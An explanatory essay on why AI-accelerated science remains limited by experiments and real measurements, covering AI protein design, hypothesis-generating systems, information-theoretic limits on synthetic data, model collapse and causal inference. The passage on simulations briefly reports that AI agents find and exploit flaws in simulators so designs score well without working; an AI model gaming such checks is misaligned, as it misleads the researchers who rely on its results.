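# Why AI-driven research still needs experiments and real-world data, and how long they take

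## Why an AI's hypothesis still has to be tested

AI systems can now read a research literature, propose explanations and design molecules in hours or days, work that used to take specialists weeks or months. In most of science, though, people still have to measure something to find out whether an explanation is true or a molecule does what it was designed to do. Once ideas are easy to produce, the speed of science and technology depends largely on how long measuring takes and how far better AI can shorten that time.

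In a 2026 protein-design campaign, Anthropic had two of its Claude models (Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview) design minibinders, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the models worked in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, with no scientific guidance after the opening prompt, while the same job can take a human specialist weeks. The company adds that testing designs in a laboratory still takes weeks.

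Two outside laboratories made the proteins Claude had designed and tested whether they bound their targets. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), the technical report, reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound, or 27%. That is a good result compared with the 10 to 15% Anthropic gives as typical for the field, but nearly three in four designs failed after passing Claude's own screening by computer. Even among the designs Claude ranked first for each target, only 49% bound. The laboratories confirmed none of the 90 designs for one target, a bacterial protein that binds the sugar maltose. For another, the inflammation signal TNFα, Opus 4.8 succeeded and the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic says it is not sure why. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but the laboratories did not know which model had designed a protein or how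 it was ranked, and Anthropic has published the designs and the binding data.

Sometimes the time and money a test would take rule out an idea before anyone tries it. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), drawing on a feature in *Nature*, describes the experience of Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She asked Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating hypotheses, how to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Overnight the system went through more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded 107. The remaining strategy, which reversed her laboratory's thinking, was to glue together the protein clusters that switch the gene on, where others had hoped to dissolve them. Some weeks later Pertl repeated the request with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate included, and Co-Scientist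 returned no viable hypothesis.

In this report, a *hypothesis* is an untested claim about the world, or an untested design that someone expects to work in it. A *test* is an observation, experiment, trial or release whose result could show that the hypothesis is wrong. Each of Claude's 1,320 sequences was a hypothesis, and each binding measurement was a test. *Non-synthetic data* are records made by measuring the world, such as the laboratories' binding curves. *Synthetic data* are records that a model or simulation produces without measurement, such as the confidence scores Claude used to rank its designs.

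A *bottleneck* is the stage that limits the speed of the whole process, so speeding up the other stages gains little. If designing a batch of proteins takes 28 days and testing it takes another 28, cutting the design work to two days shortens the round from 56 days to 30. Even an AI that then cut the design time to zero would save only two more days.

### The argument in three premises

The worry that slow testing will limit fast thinking is older than today's AI systems. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, set it out in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008). He was criticizing the idea of the Singularity, in which a smarter-than-human AI improves itself and then solves technical problems so quickly that nobody can picture the world afterwards. In one version he quotes, the AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to peptide laboratories, and two days later receives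 by courier a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a nanomachine.

Kelly calls the mistake *thinkism*, the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could work out how a cell ages just by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He expects AI to speed up science, perhaps a great deal, but not to produce instant results. Eighteen years later, the opening of the courier scenario looks almost ordinary, because AI now designs proteins and laboratories make them to order. But the laboratory stage still takes weeks, and most of Claude's designs failed at the first measurement.

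Kelly argues mainly by example, and his examples run together claims that could fail separately:

1. Existing data leave many hypotheses standing.
2. Only new measurement can decide among them.
3. Measurement takes time that thinking cannot remove.

If two hypotheses predict the same results for everything measured so far, reasoning over those results will not show which is true. For example, health records may show that patients who took a drug lived longer, but this may have happened because the drug worked or because doctors gave it to healthier patients. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that records of the past establish correlations but cannot, without further assumptions, reliably predict what happens under conditions nobody has tried. These researchers are unlikely to doubt the value of AI in science, since they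 all work at Google DeepMind and one of them helped to build Co-Scientist.

Critics can argue that people have drawn far too little from the data they already have. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives the example of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists first saw the DNA sequences behind it in bacteria in the 1980s but learned only in the 2000s that the sequences belong to an immune system. By Amodei's count, it took 25 years for anyone to realize that the system could be repurposed for editing genes. Many other results are never published. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes a model that learned from old records of materials synthesis, including failed reactions. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that human experts chose.

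*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, goes further and argues that a better reasoner needs less information. Its example is a study in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels. This example seems to me weak, or at least to support the opposite conclusion, because the respondents already knew Napoleon's face and only had to pick it out from the faces they remembered. The CRISPR case is stronger, although part of those 25 years was spent finding out what the sequences do. It suggests that the existing record can contain valuable hypotheses that nobody has noticed, but it does not show that the record can confirm them. Researchers still had to edit genes to learn that the method worked.

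A program can simulate a molecule, a reactor or an atmosphere thousands of times without new measurements. Kelly replies that somebody must test the simulation too, and that this testing can go only as fast as the real process. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI agents are good at finding and exploiting flaws in a simulator, so a design can score well without working. They would use simulations to filter designs but not to replace experiments. Claude's ranking acted as such a filter. It raised the odds from about one in four to about one in two, and laboratory tests were still needed to determine the results.

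Still, some hypotheses don't need a new experiment. A computer can check a mathematical proof without any measurements. And where engineers have compared a simulator with reality many times under similar conditions, its prediction for a new design may be good enough to act on without testing that design first, because the earlier measurements support it.

The claim about time draws the most varied objections. *Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose more useful ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand, but offers no case to support that ratio. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects robots and round-the-clock laboratories to industrialise trial and error in biology. Adaptyv, one of the two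 laboratories that tested Claude's proteins, says its automated equipment runs the same experiments many times faster and more cheaply, though it sells this service and has an interest in saying so.

Anthropic's campaign gives these critics some support. The laboratories tested the designs in large batches, so 1,320 hypotheses did not require 1,320 separate waits. But parallel testing helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and it cannot shorten an experiment that has to follow an animal for a year. Choosing experiments better can reduce how many must be run in sequence. The dispute is therefore about how many tests must follow one another and how long each must last, and both vary greatly between fields.

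### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tries to give these quantities a framework. He imagines "powerful AI" as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed and able to direct laboratory work through a computer. He doesn't believe such a system would transform the world within seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time even for a genius. He also rejects the opposite extreme, that real-world data and social factors already limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible, because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would drastically speed up progress. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising this second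 view as a serious concern, though he doesn't think they fully hold it.

Between the extremes, he offers a list of five things that limit what intelligence can do, and he calls the list a guess:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to come in sequence because each builds on the one before.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose among them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.
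- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast grows tenfold each day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely buys only three more days.
- Constraints from humans, among them legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy that it takes to erase a bit of information.

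The need for data closely matches the premise about missing evidence, and the speed of the outside world closely matches the premise about slow measurement. Intrinsic complexity is a different kind of limit, because a chaotic system stays unpredictable in the long run even to someone who has thoroughly tested the underlying theory.

Amodei uses a term from economics to think about these limits together. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. If an air force has ten planes and ten pilots, for example, an eleventh pilot doesn't let it fly any more planes at once. *Marginal returns to intelligence* describe how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. When a missing measurement limits progress, the return may be close to zero for now.

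Amodei expects AI to find ways around the other limits over time, for instance by inventing a cell-culture method that replaces an animal experiment, or by designing an instrument that collects the missing data. His forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years relies on this possibility. He argues that a small number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, make the most important discoveries in biology, which suggests that these discoveries depend more on skill than on long random search. This is evidence that greater intelligence would produce better tools, but it doesn't show how long each tool would take to build and test, and Amodei himself expects some minimum delay to remain.

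### The scarcity inversion

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, considers what would hold science back if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer. He calls his answer the *scarcity inversion*. Hypotheses, software and analyses, which have been scarce because expert time is scarce, would become plentiful. Science would instead be limited by the selection of worthwhile questions, access to the physical world, validation (deciding which claims the evidence supports) and the authority of institutions that can answer for a decision.

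He illustrates this with a hypothetical search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut them to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but only two fit into the instrument's schedule. Doubling the number of proposed compositions would change very little about how many get tested on the instrument.

DeBardeleben argues that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something inference cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or public legitimacy, which has to come from an institution. He is answering an objection that he raises himself and calls serious. Selection and validation are largely reasoning, so if reasoning becomes plentiful, capable agents should make them plentiful too, and two of the four scarcities start to look temporary.

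The reply works, but only for part of his list. Access to the physical world and institutional authority survive the objection. Selection and validation survive it only to the extent that they depend on missing measurements, and better selection would also reduce the number of measurements a project needs. In the imaginary search, the crowded schedule would matter little to an agent that could reliably pick the two best compositions out of forty. It is uncertain whether agents can choose that well without more data. In protein design they seem unable to do so yet, since the top choices in one ranking bind half the time.

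Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of physical validation stays high "in the absence of major investments in scientific infrastructure". More instruments would let DeBardeleben's programme test all six of its synthesised materials, but would not shorten a test that has to expose a material to heat for a year.

### Testing and adoption

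A new technology can be late because people do not yet know whether it works, or because they know it works and still do not use it. The first delay is the subject here. The second has other causes, such as cost, habit, regulation and fear, and faster experiments would not remove it.

Amodei's essay gives examples of both testing delays and adoption delays, although it groups them under human constraints. He names nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that work well technically but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. In biomedicine, by contrast, drugs are slow to develop, but doctors and patients generally use them once they exist. A clinical trial counts as testing even where the law requires it, because it could show that the drug fails. If the trial succeeds, the time a health system then takes to offer the drug counts as adoption.

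Testing and adoption can overlap, since releasing a product to the public can itself be a test, and people then adopt it before they know how well it works. This could happen with Amodei's most ambitious prediction, that powerful AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years. He concedes in a footnote that nobody may be able to tell by then whether it has. People could be taking the treatment for decades before enough of them had either reached 150 or died younger to show whether it worked.

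## What generated data can and cannot add

When measuring is slow, a computer might be able to generate the missing data instead. A language model can write thousands of plausible patient records in an afternoon, and a physics program can simulate particle collisions that no accelerator has produced. Generated data can sometimes replace measurements, but it can also just repeat what people already knew or guessed.

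### The data processing inequality

Information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty, sets an upper limit on what generated data can add. Let θ be an unknown fact about the world, D the data that somebody has measured, and S the synthetic data that a program makes from D alone. The *data processing inequality* is

I(θ;S) ≤ I(θ;D)

Here I(θ;D) is the *mutual information* between the fact θ and the data D, which is how much seeing D reduces uncertainty about θ on average, in bits. If θ is equally likely to be any of eight values and D always narrows them to four, D carries one bit about θ. However a program processes D, its output carries at most that one bit about θ.

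The proof takes a few lines. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, count the information that D and S hold together in two ways:

I(θ;D) + I(θ;S|D) = I(θ;S) + I(θ;D|S)

The term I(θ;S|D) is the information about θ that S would add for somebody who already has D. It equals zero because the program had only D to work from. So I(θ;S) equals I(θ;D) minus I(θ;D|S), and since mutual information is never negative, S can contain no more information about θ than D does. Adding random numbers makes the output more varied but no more informative about θ, because the random numbers are unrelated to θ.

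Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. The best estimate of its chance of heads is 0.6, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in such an estimate) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.049. A program then simulates a coin with a chance of exactly 0.6 and tosses it a million times. Anyone who mistakes those tosses for real ones will calculate a standard error of about 0.0005, but the simulated tosses only measure the simulated coin. If the real coin's chance of heads is 0.55, the estimate from the 100 real tosses is off by about one standard error, which is common. Someone who treated the simulated tosses as real would wrongly rule out 0.55, because it would appear to be about a hundred standard errors from the estimate.

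D has to include everything the program used. If the programmer also knew how the coin was bent and had measurements of similar coins, that knowledge would be part of D, and the generated tosses could reflect it. This matters for simulators because they often use physical laws based on centuries of measurement.

### What computation can bring out

AI systems do learn from data they generate themselves, which the inequality seems to rule out. The best-known case is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and the rules determined who won each one. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28 games,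 drew 72 and lost none. It also found the most common human openings on its own.

The inequality implies that those 44 million games contain no information about chess that was not already in the rules. But only a reasoner with unlimited computation could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone. Any other reasoner can learn a great deal about which moves are good by playing the games out.

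Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this observation into a definition. They fix a set V of prediction methods that a reasoner can actually carry out. The *usable information* that X gives about Y is the amount by which X improves the best prediction of Y available within V:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V is the lowest average prediction error that any method in V can achieve. The methods predict without X in the first term and with X in the second. The paper's example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Someone with unlimited computation could work out the opponent's plans from the messages, so in the standard theory they are as informative as the plain text. They give almost no usable information to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting them therefore creates usable information,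 whereas under the data processing inequality, processing data cannot create information in the standard sense.

Usable information measures how well somebody can predict. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much there is to learn. It uses the program that describes a dataset most briefly within a fixed computing budget, counting both the program's length and the bits needed to record whatever it fails to predict. The program's length is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner with that budget can extract. The remaining bits are noise to that learner.

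Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off by a fixed rule, based on each cell's own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. The models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving throughout training on rule 54, which had by far the highest epiplexity. The three generating programs are almost identical and take equally little computation to run, so the amount of generated data is a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from it. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

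These results show that generated data can be useful, but the million coin tosses still add no information about the coin's bias. Decryption reveals the opponent's plans only because the messages already contain them. With the coin, the count of 60 heads in 100 already contains everything those 100 tosses can show about the bias. More computation helps when the known rules and data determine an answer that nobody has worked out yet, but only another measurement will help when they leave the answer open.

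Finzi and colleagues raise the possibility that synthetic data could in principle replace all natural data, if a large enough computer could simulate the processes that produce natural data. The simulation would still need the right laws and starting conditions, which people have to get by measuring. Finzi and colleagues also expect that simulating natural data from the basic laws of physics would take more computation than any physically possible observer could have.

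### Model collapse

The problem in the coin example gets worse if each model learns from the one before it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this effect, called *model collapse*, in *Nature* in 2024. In the basic design, researchers train a model on real data, have it generate a new dataset, train the next model on that dataset, and repeat. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding for text, where rare patterns fade from the output and its variety shrinks from one generation to the next.

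When each model in a chain learns only from the previous model's output, sampling alone is enough to lose information. A sample of 100 will miss an event with a 1-in-200 chance about 61% of the time. A model that copies the frequencies in a sample without the event gives it zero probability, so no later model in the chain can bring it back. The estimated frequencies of common events drift too. If somebody estimates a coin's bias from 100 tosses, generates 100 new tosses from that estimate, and keeps repeating the process, the estimate will eventually be that the coin always lands the same way.

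Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that this design discards the old data at every step, whereas on the internet old and new data accumulate. They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. In one arm, each model's output replaced the previous training set. In the other, they added it to all the earlier data, including the original stories. Error on held-out stories rose with each round when the data was replaced, and stayed level or fell when it accumulated. The fall may partly reflect longer training, because larger datasets meant more training steps. The "real" stories were also synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them.

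Gerstgrasser and colleagues got similar results with a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. With a model that generates faces, accumulation slowed the damage, but the error still rose slowly and the faces lost details such as glasses. For simple linear models, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that under replacement the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that argument to prove that under accumulation the error stays below a fixed limit.

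The same calculation for the coin shows what accumulation achieves. The table assumes that the coin's true chance of heads is 0.6.

| Tosses behind the estimate | Standard error they seem to give | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 1,000,000 generated from the first estimate | 0.0005 | 0.049 |
| 100 generated, tenth batch in a chain of replacements | about 0.05 | 0.15 |
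| 100 real and 900 generated, accumulated over ten batches | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 real | 0.015 | 0.015 |

With accumulation, the error would never exceed 0.063, however many batches followed. But the estimate is still slightly worse than the one from the 100 real tosses alone, and its error is about four times as large as with 1,000 real tosses.

Some of the disagreement about collapse therefore comes from different definitions of the word. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would have given. The coin example with accumulating data avoids collapse under the first definition but not the second. The second definition is the relevant one for anyone hoping to replace experiments, because it compares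 the generated data with the measurements it would replace.

Recent work agrees on what happens when training data is all synthetic or mostly real. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a model stayed stable when 90% of its training data in each round was fresh and real. For mixtures in between, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) says the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data that researchers keep and the growth of the training set. It also cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

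Li and colleagues explain why training on generated data can still work well. In the successful cases, something outside the model, such as a proof checker, a software test or an experiment, determines which outputs are kept. If E is that outside signal, the limit on the trained model's information about θ rises from I(θ;D) to I(θ;D) + I(θ;E|D). Without such a signal, a model can drift badly. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether answers met a set of requirements, using its own earlier judgements as training data. Although each round of criticism looked reasonable on its own, its judgements of the same answers grew harsher every round until it rejected nearly all of them.

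Their category of outside signals includes both proof checkers and experiments, and the difference matters here. A proof checker works out the consequences of rules that people already have, while an experiment can provide information that no amount of computing would have produced.

### Where generated data get their truth

The accuracy of generated data can depend on exact rules (as in a chess game), on a simulator that people have checked against measurements (as in a computed airflow), or only on a model's own guesses (as in an invented patient record).

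Suppose a program generates a chess game in which White gives up a queen and forces checkmate nine moves later. The checkmate can be confirmed from the rules alone, without measuring anything. Black may have had a better defence, but a deeper search can find that out too. Mathematical proofs can also be checked without measurement. Bisht and colleagues note that a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, gives a result within seconds. For a new material, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, and an attempt to make the material can take months.

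Simulations of airflow over a wing start from well-tested equations of fluid motion. Computing every small eddy usually takes too much computing time, so engineers approximate turbulence with formulas tuned to measured flows. For a wing much like those already measured, the program can reliably predict lift that nobody has measured. This is consistent with the inequality, because D includes the equations and all the earlier wind-tunnel tests. Near a stall, when the air separates from the wing, the same formulas may no longer hold. The output will look just as precise, and only a comparison with a real flow will show whether it is right.

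Particle physicists face this problem on a large scale. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) report in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that a full simulation of one collision in a detector takes 1 to 10 seconds, and that an analysis may need billions of them. AI models that learn to imitate the simulator can run 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. But even when each imitated collision looks realistic, the collection can have the wrong statistics, and physicists may then announce a particle that doesn't exist or miss a real one. The AI model therefore has to match the simulator, which itself has to match real detector data.

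The patient record is the weakest of the three. A language model might describe a 60-year-old woman whose blood pressure fell by 12 points on a new drug. If nobody has ever taken that drug, the 12 points are a guess based on other drugs and other patients. The guess may be good enough to help researchers plan a trial or test their software. But a million such records would have the same problem as the million coin tosses, because they would only give a very precise estimate of the model's assumptions. Claude's confidence scores for its protein designs were similar guesses, useful mainly for choosing what to test.

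One generated file can contain all three sorts of claim, so it makes more sense to sort the claims than the files. The rules of chess determine whether a queen sacrifice works, but not how often human players would fall for it. In the patient record, the dose per kilogram is arithmetic. The level of the drug in her blood could come from a model that researchers have checked against real patients, if the drug is similar enough to the ones those patients took. Robot simulators, virtual cells and simulated consumers also combine measured parts with guessed ones. A result from any of them is only as reliable as the least reliable part it depends on.

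## How much can be concluded from existing data

Generated data cannot replace measurements that nobody has made, but people may be making poor use of existing ones. If so, a much better reasoner could learn a lot from existing data and would need few new experiments.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known version of this claim comes from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a code at one bit per second, and a world full of Einsteins studies the signal. From a few million bits at a time, they work out the physics of the aliens sending it, and they eventually outwit the aliens. The humans represent a fast AI, and the slow aliens represent present-day people. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He says that a superintelligence with a webcam would be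 considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit. A yes-or-no observation can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Someone choosing among a billion equally likely theories would therefore need about 30 such observations, even with perfect reasoning. A reasoner who ruled out a quarter of the theories each time would need about 72, and one who ruled out 1% would need about 2,000. Yudkowsky thinks people are closer to the least efficient of these. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits, far more than 30, but only the bits that the theories predict differently help to choose between them.

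In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal granted that a superintelligence could learn a surprising amount from a few frames, such as that the red patch is a solid three-dimensional object and that it speeds up as it falls. But additional frames quickly become less useful, and frame 2,001 shows almost nothing that the first 2,000 did not. Higher resolution doesn't always help either, since a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on is no more useful than a low-resolution one.

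In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, yet two apples falling side by side do not seem to move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small, but this doesn't affect his argument, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it.) Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

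The evidence for general relativity is even harder to detect in a picture. It included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the slight bending of starlight near the Sun. For an apple falling in a room, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by around one part in a billion, or roughly a millionth of a pixel in a picture a thousand pixels high. titotal also admits that both of his sample pictures, an apple and some grass, are computer graphics, drawn by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

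These arguments are effective against the idea that a few frames would make either theory likely. They are less effective against what Yudkowsky wrote, which is only that relativity would be one of the hypotheses. One of titotal's alternative explanations for the falling apple is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, and Einstein used much the same idea in developing general relativity. A brilliant reasoner might well come up with the theory. But anyone who wants to skip an experiment needs grounds for relying on a theory, and a few frames of a falling apple don't provide them.

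Finding a scientific law can be fairly easy once the right measurements exist. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, an early program that rediscovered the form of well-known laws by searching tables of numbers for constant ratios and products. The search required little intelligence because people had already chosen what to measure and measured it.

### When several theories fit

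Philosophers of science call it *underdetermination* when the same data fit more than one theory. For example, every apple dropped in a room is about the same distance from the Earth's centre. A theory that gravity weakens with the square of the distance can therefore predict the same fall as a theory that it weakens with the cube, if each has a suitable constant. Even a million videos of apples falling in that room would not show which theory is correct.

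The Moon's orbit can distinguish an inverse-square law of gravity from an inverse-cube law. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on Earth, so its acceleration towards the Earth should be 3,600 times smaller than the apple's under the square law and 216,000 times smaller under the cube law. Newton compared the two accelerations and got a ratio close to 3,600. He needed no new measurements, because astronomers already knew the Moon's distance and how long it takes to orbit the Earth.

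This supports part of Yudkowsky's case. A better reasoner would notice more often that an old measurement from another field can settle a question, and would be better at working out which new measurement to make when the old ones can't. But when two theories fit all the existing data equally well, even the best reasoner can only choose the simpler one, as scientists often do, and that choice can be wrong. For example, titotal points out that the simplest conclusion from the evidence of the apples alone is that apples do not attract each other.

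### Cause and effect

Observational data have another weakness, which remains even with unlimited data. Suppose a laboratory looks at 1,000 cells and records whether a certain gene is on (X = 1) and whether the cell is swollen (Y = 1).

| | Swollen | Not swollen |
|---|---|---|
| Gene on | 400 | 100 |
| Gene off | 100 | 400 |

The gene may cause the swelling (X→Y). In that case, the gene turns on at random in half the cells, and whether a cell swells matches whether its gene is on 80% of the time. Alternatively, the swelling may turn on the gene (Y→X). Then half the cells swell at random, and the gene matches the swelling 80% of the time. In both cases, the share of cells that swell and have the gene on is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the other three shares are also the same. Observing a billion more cells would give the same proportions, so it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

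Now someone switches the gene on in every cell. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this is do(X = 1), and the two explanations finally disagree:

- If X→Y, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8.
- If Y→X, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5, because the gene has no effect on swelling.

Pearl distinguishes three levels of question: what people will see, what will happen if they intervene, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues (2022) proved that complete knowledge at one level almost never settles all the questions at a higher one, a result called the *causal hierarchy theorem*. "Almost never" here means that exceptions exist, but a causal system picked at random has zero probability of being one.

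The theorem applies to data without assumptions. If the laboratory also knew that the swelling always started before the gene came on, it could rule out X→Y without an experiment. With more variables, the pattern of correlations can sometimes rule out particular causes, if the researcher assumes that nothing hidden produces the same pattern. But researchers have to justify these assumptions, often with earlier experiments.

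The scientific record includes many experiments as well as observations. Researchers have switched genes on, given drugs and changed temperatures, so an AI that reads the literature has the results of millions of past interventions. Existing data can't show the effects of interventions that nobody has tried and that past ones don't predict.

### What the record has already yielded

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, formed a medical hypothesis by combining findings from separate papers. Some reported that fish oil made blood less viscous. Others reported that blood was unusually viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. King recounts that no publication had directly connected fish oil with the syndrome. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people who had it.

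Three years later, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues (1989) tested the idea in a clinical trial. They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks and exposed their hands to cold. Fish oil delayed the attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. The trial was small, but it supported Swanson's idea and added a distinction he had not drawn from his reading.

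King argues that many hypotheses may be hidden in the literature in this way, because no person can read all of it. An AI can read far more, so there is good reason to expect many more finds like Swanson's. It is less clear how long they would keep coming. DeBardeleben cites an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system built a network of ideas over up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the system further from where it had started, although it kept finding new connections among them. This was only one system, and a stronger model might go further before stalling.

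AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the most impressive case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Finding one shape by experiment could take a laboratory months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids, partly by comparing related proteins from different species. Positions that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. King reports that AlphaFold's database now contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

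DeepMind said in 2020 that it had trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 experimentally determined protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, where laboratories have been depositing them since 1971. The data bank's managers have estimated that determining a structure again would cost about $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing the training structures would cost about $17 billion. The originals took nearly 50 years to collect.

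AlphaFold has given biologists more than a thousand predicted structures for every structure it learned from. This is strong evidence that existing data can contain far more than people have been able to get out of them. AlphaFold worked because the 170,000 structures it learned from were accurate, in a standard format, and the same kind of data it had to predict. Few other fields have data like this, and to get them, researchers would first have to make the measurements.

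### Co-Scientist's proposals

Google's Co-Scientist, which proposed the strategy against the cancer protein MYC, works mainly from published papers. Its agents propose, debate and rank hypotheses. DeBardeleben notes that Co-Scientist's developers evaluated it in three areas of biomedicine, and that human experts chose which proposals to test in the laboratory. The successes therefore reflect the experts' judgement as well as the system's output.

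In one task, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts picked some of these drugs for testing, and several killed leukaemia cells or stopped them growing in laboratory dishes. In another task, Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of target for treating liver scarring. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown in the laboratory. These results are encouraging, but many drugs that work on cells in a dish later fail in patients.

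In the third task, the researchers already knew the answer. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The DNA travels in a shell that attaches to tails made by different viruses, and each kind of tail fits different bacteria. The team had confirmed this in experiments but had not yet published it. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days.

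Co-Scientist had been able to read a 2023 paper in which the same group described how the DNA takes tails from viruses. Penadés told *New Scientist* in 2025 that all the pieces were already in print and that the system had put them together. This is useful, and it resembles what Swanson did. Newspapers reported that the AI had solved in two days a problem that had taken scientists a decade, but the result doesn't show that Co-Scientist could have replaced the decade of work, because some of that work had produced the pieces.

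### Anthropic's enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, made the larger claim that AI agents had discovered a new enzyme system with "only high-level direction" from its scientists (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA and have many uses in biotechnology. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes and picked 20 to examine more closely.

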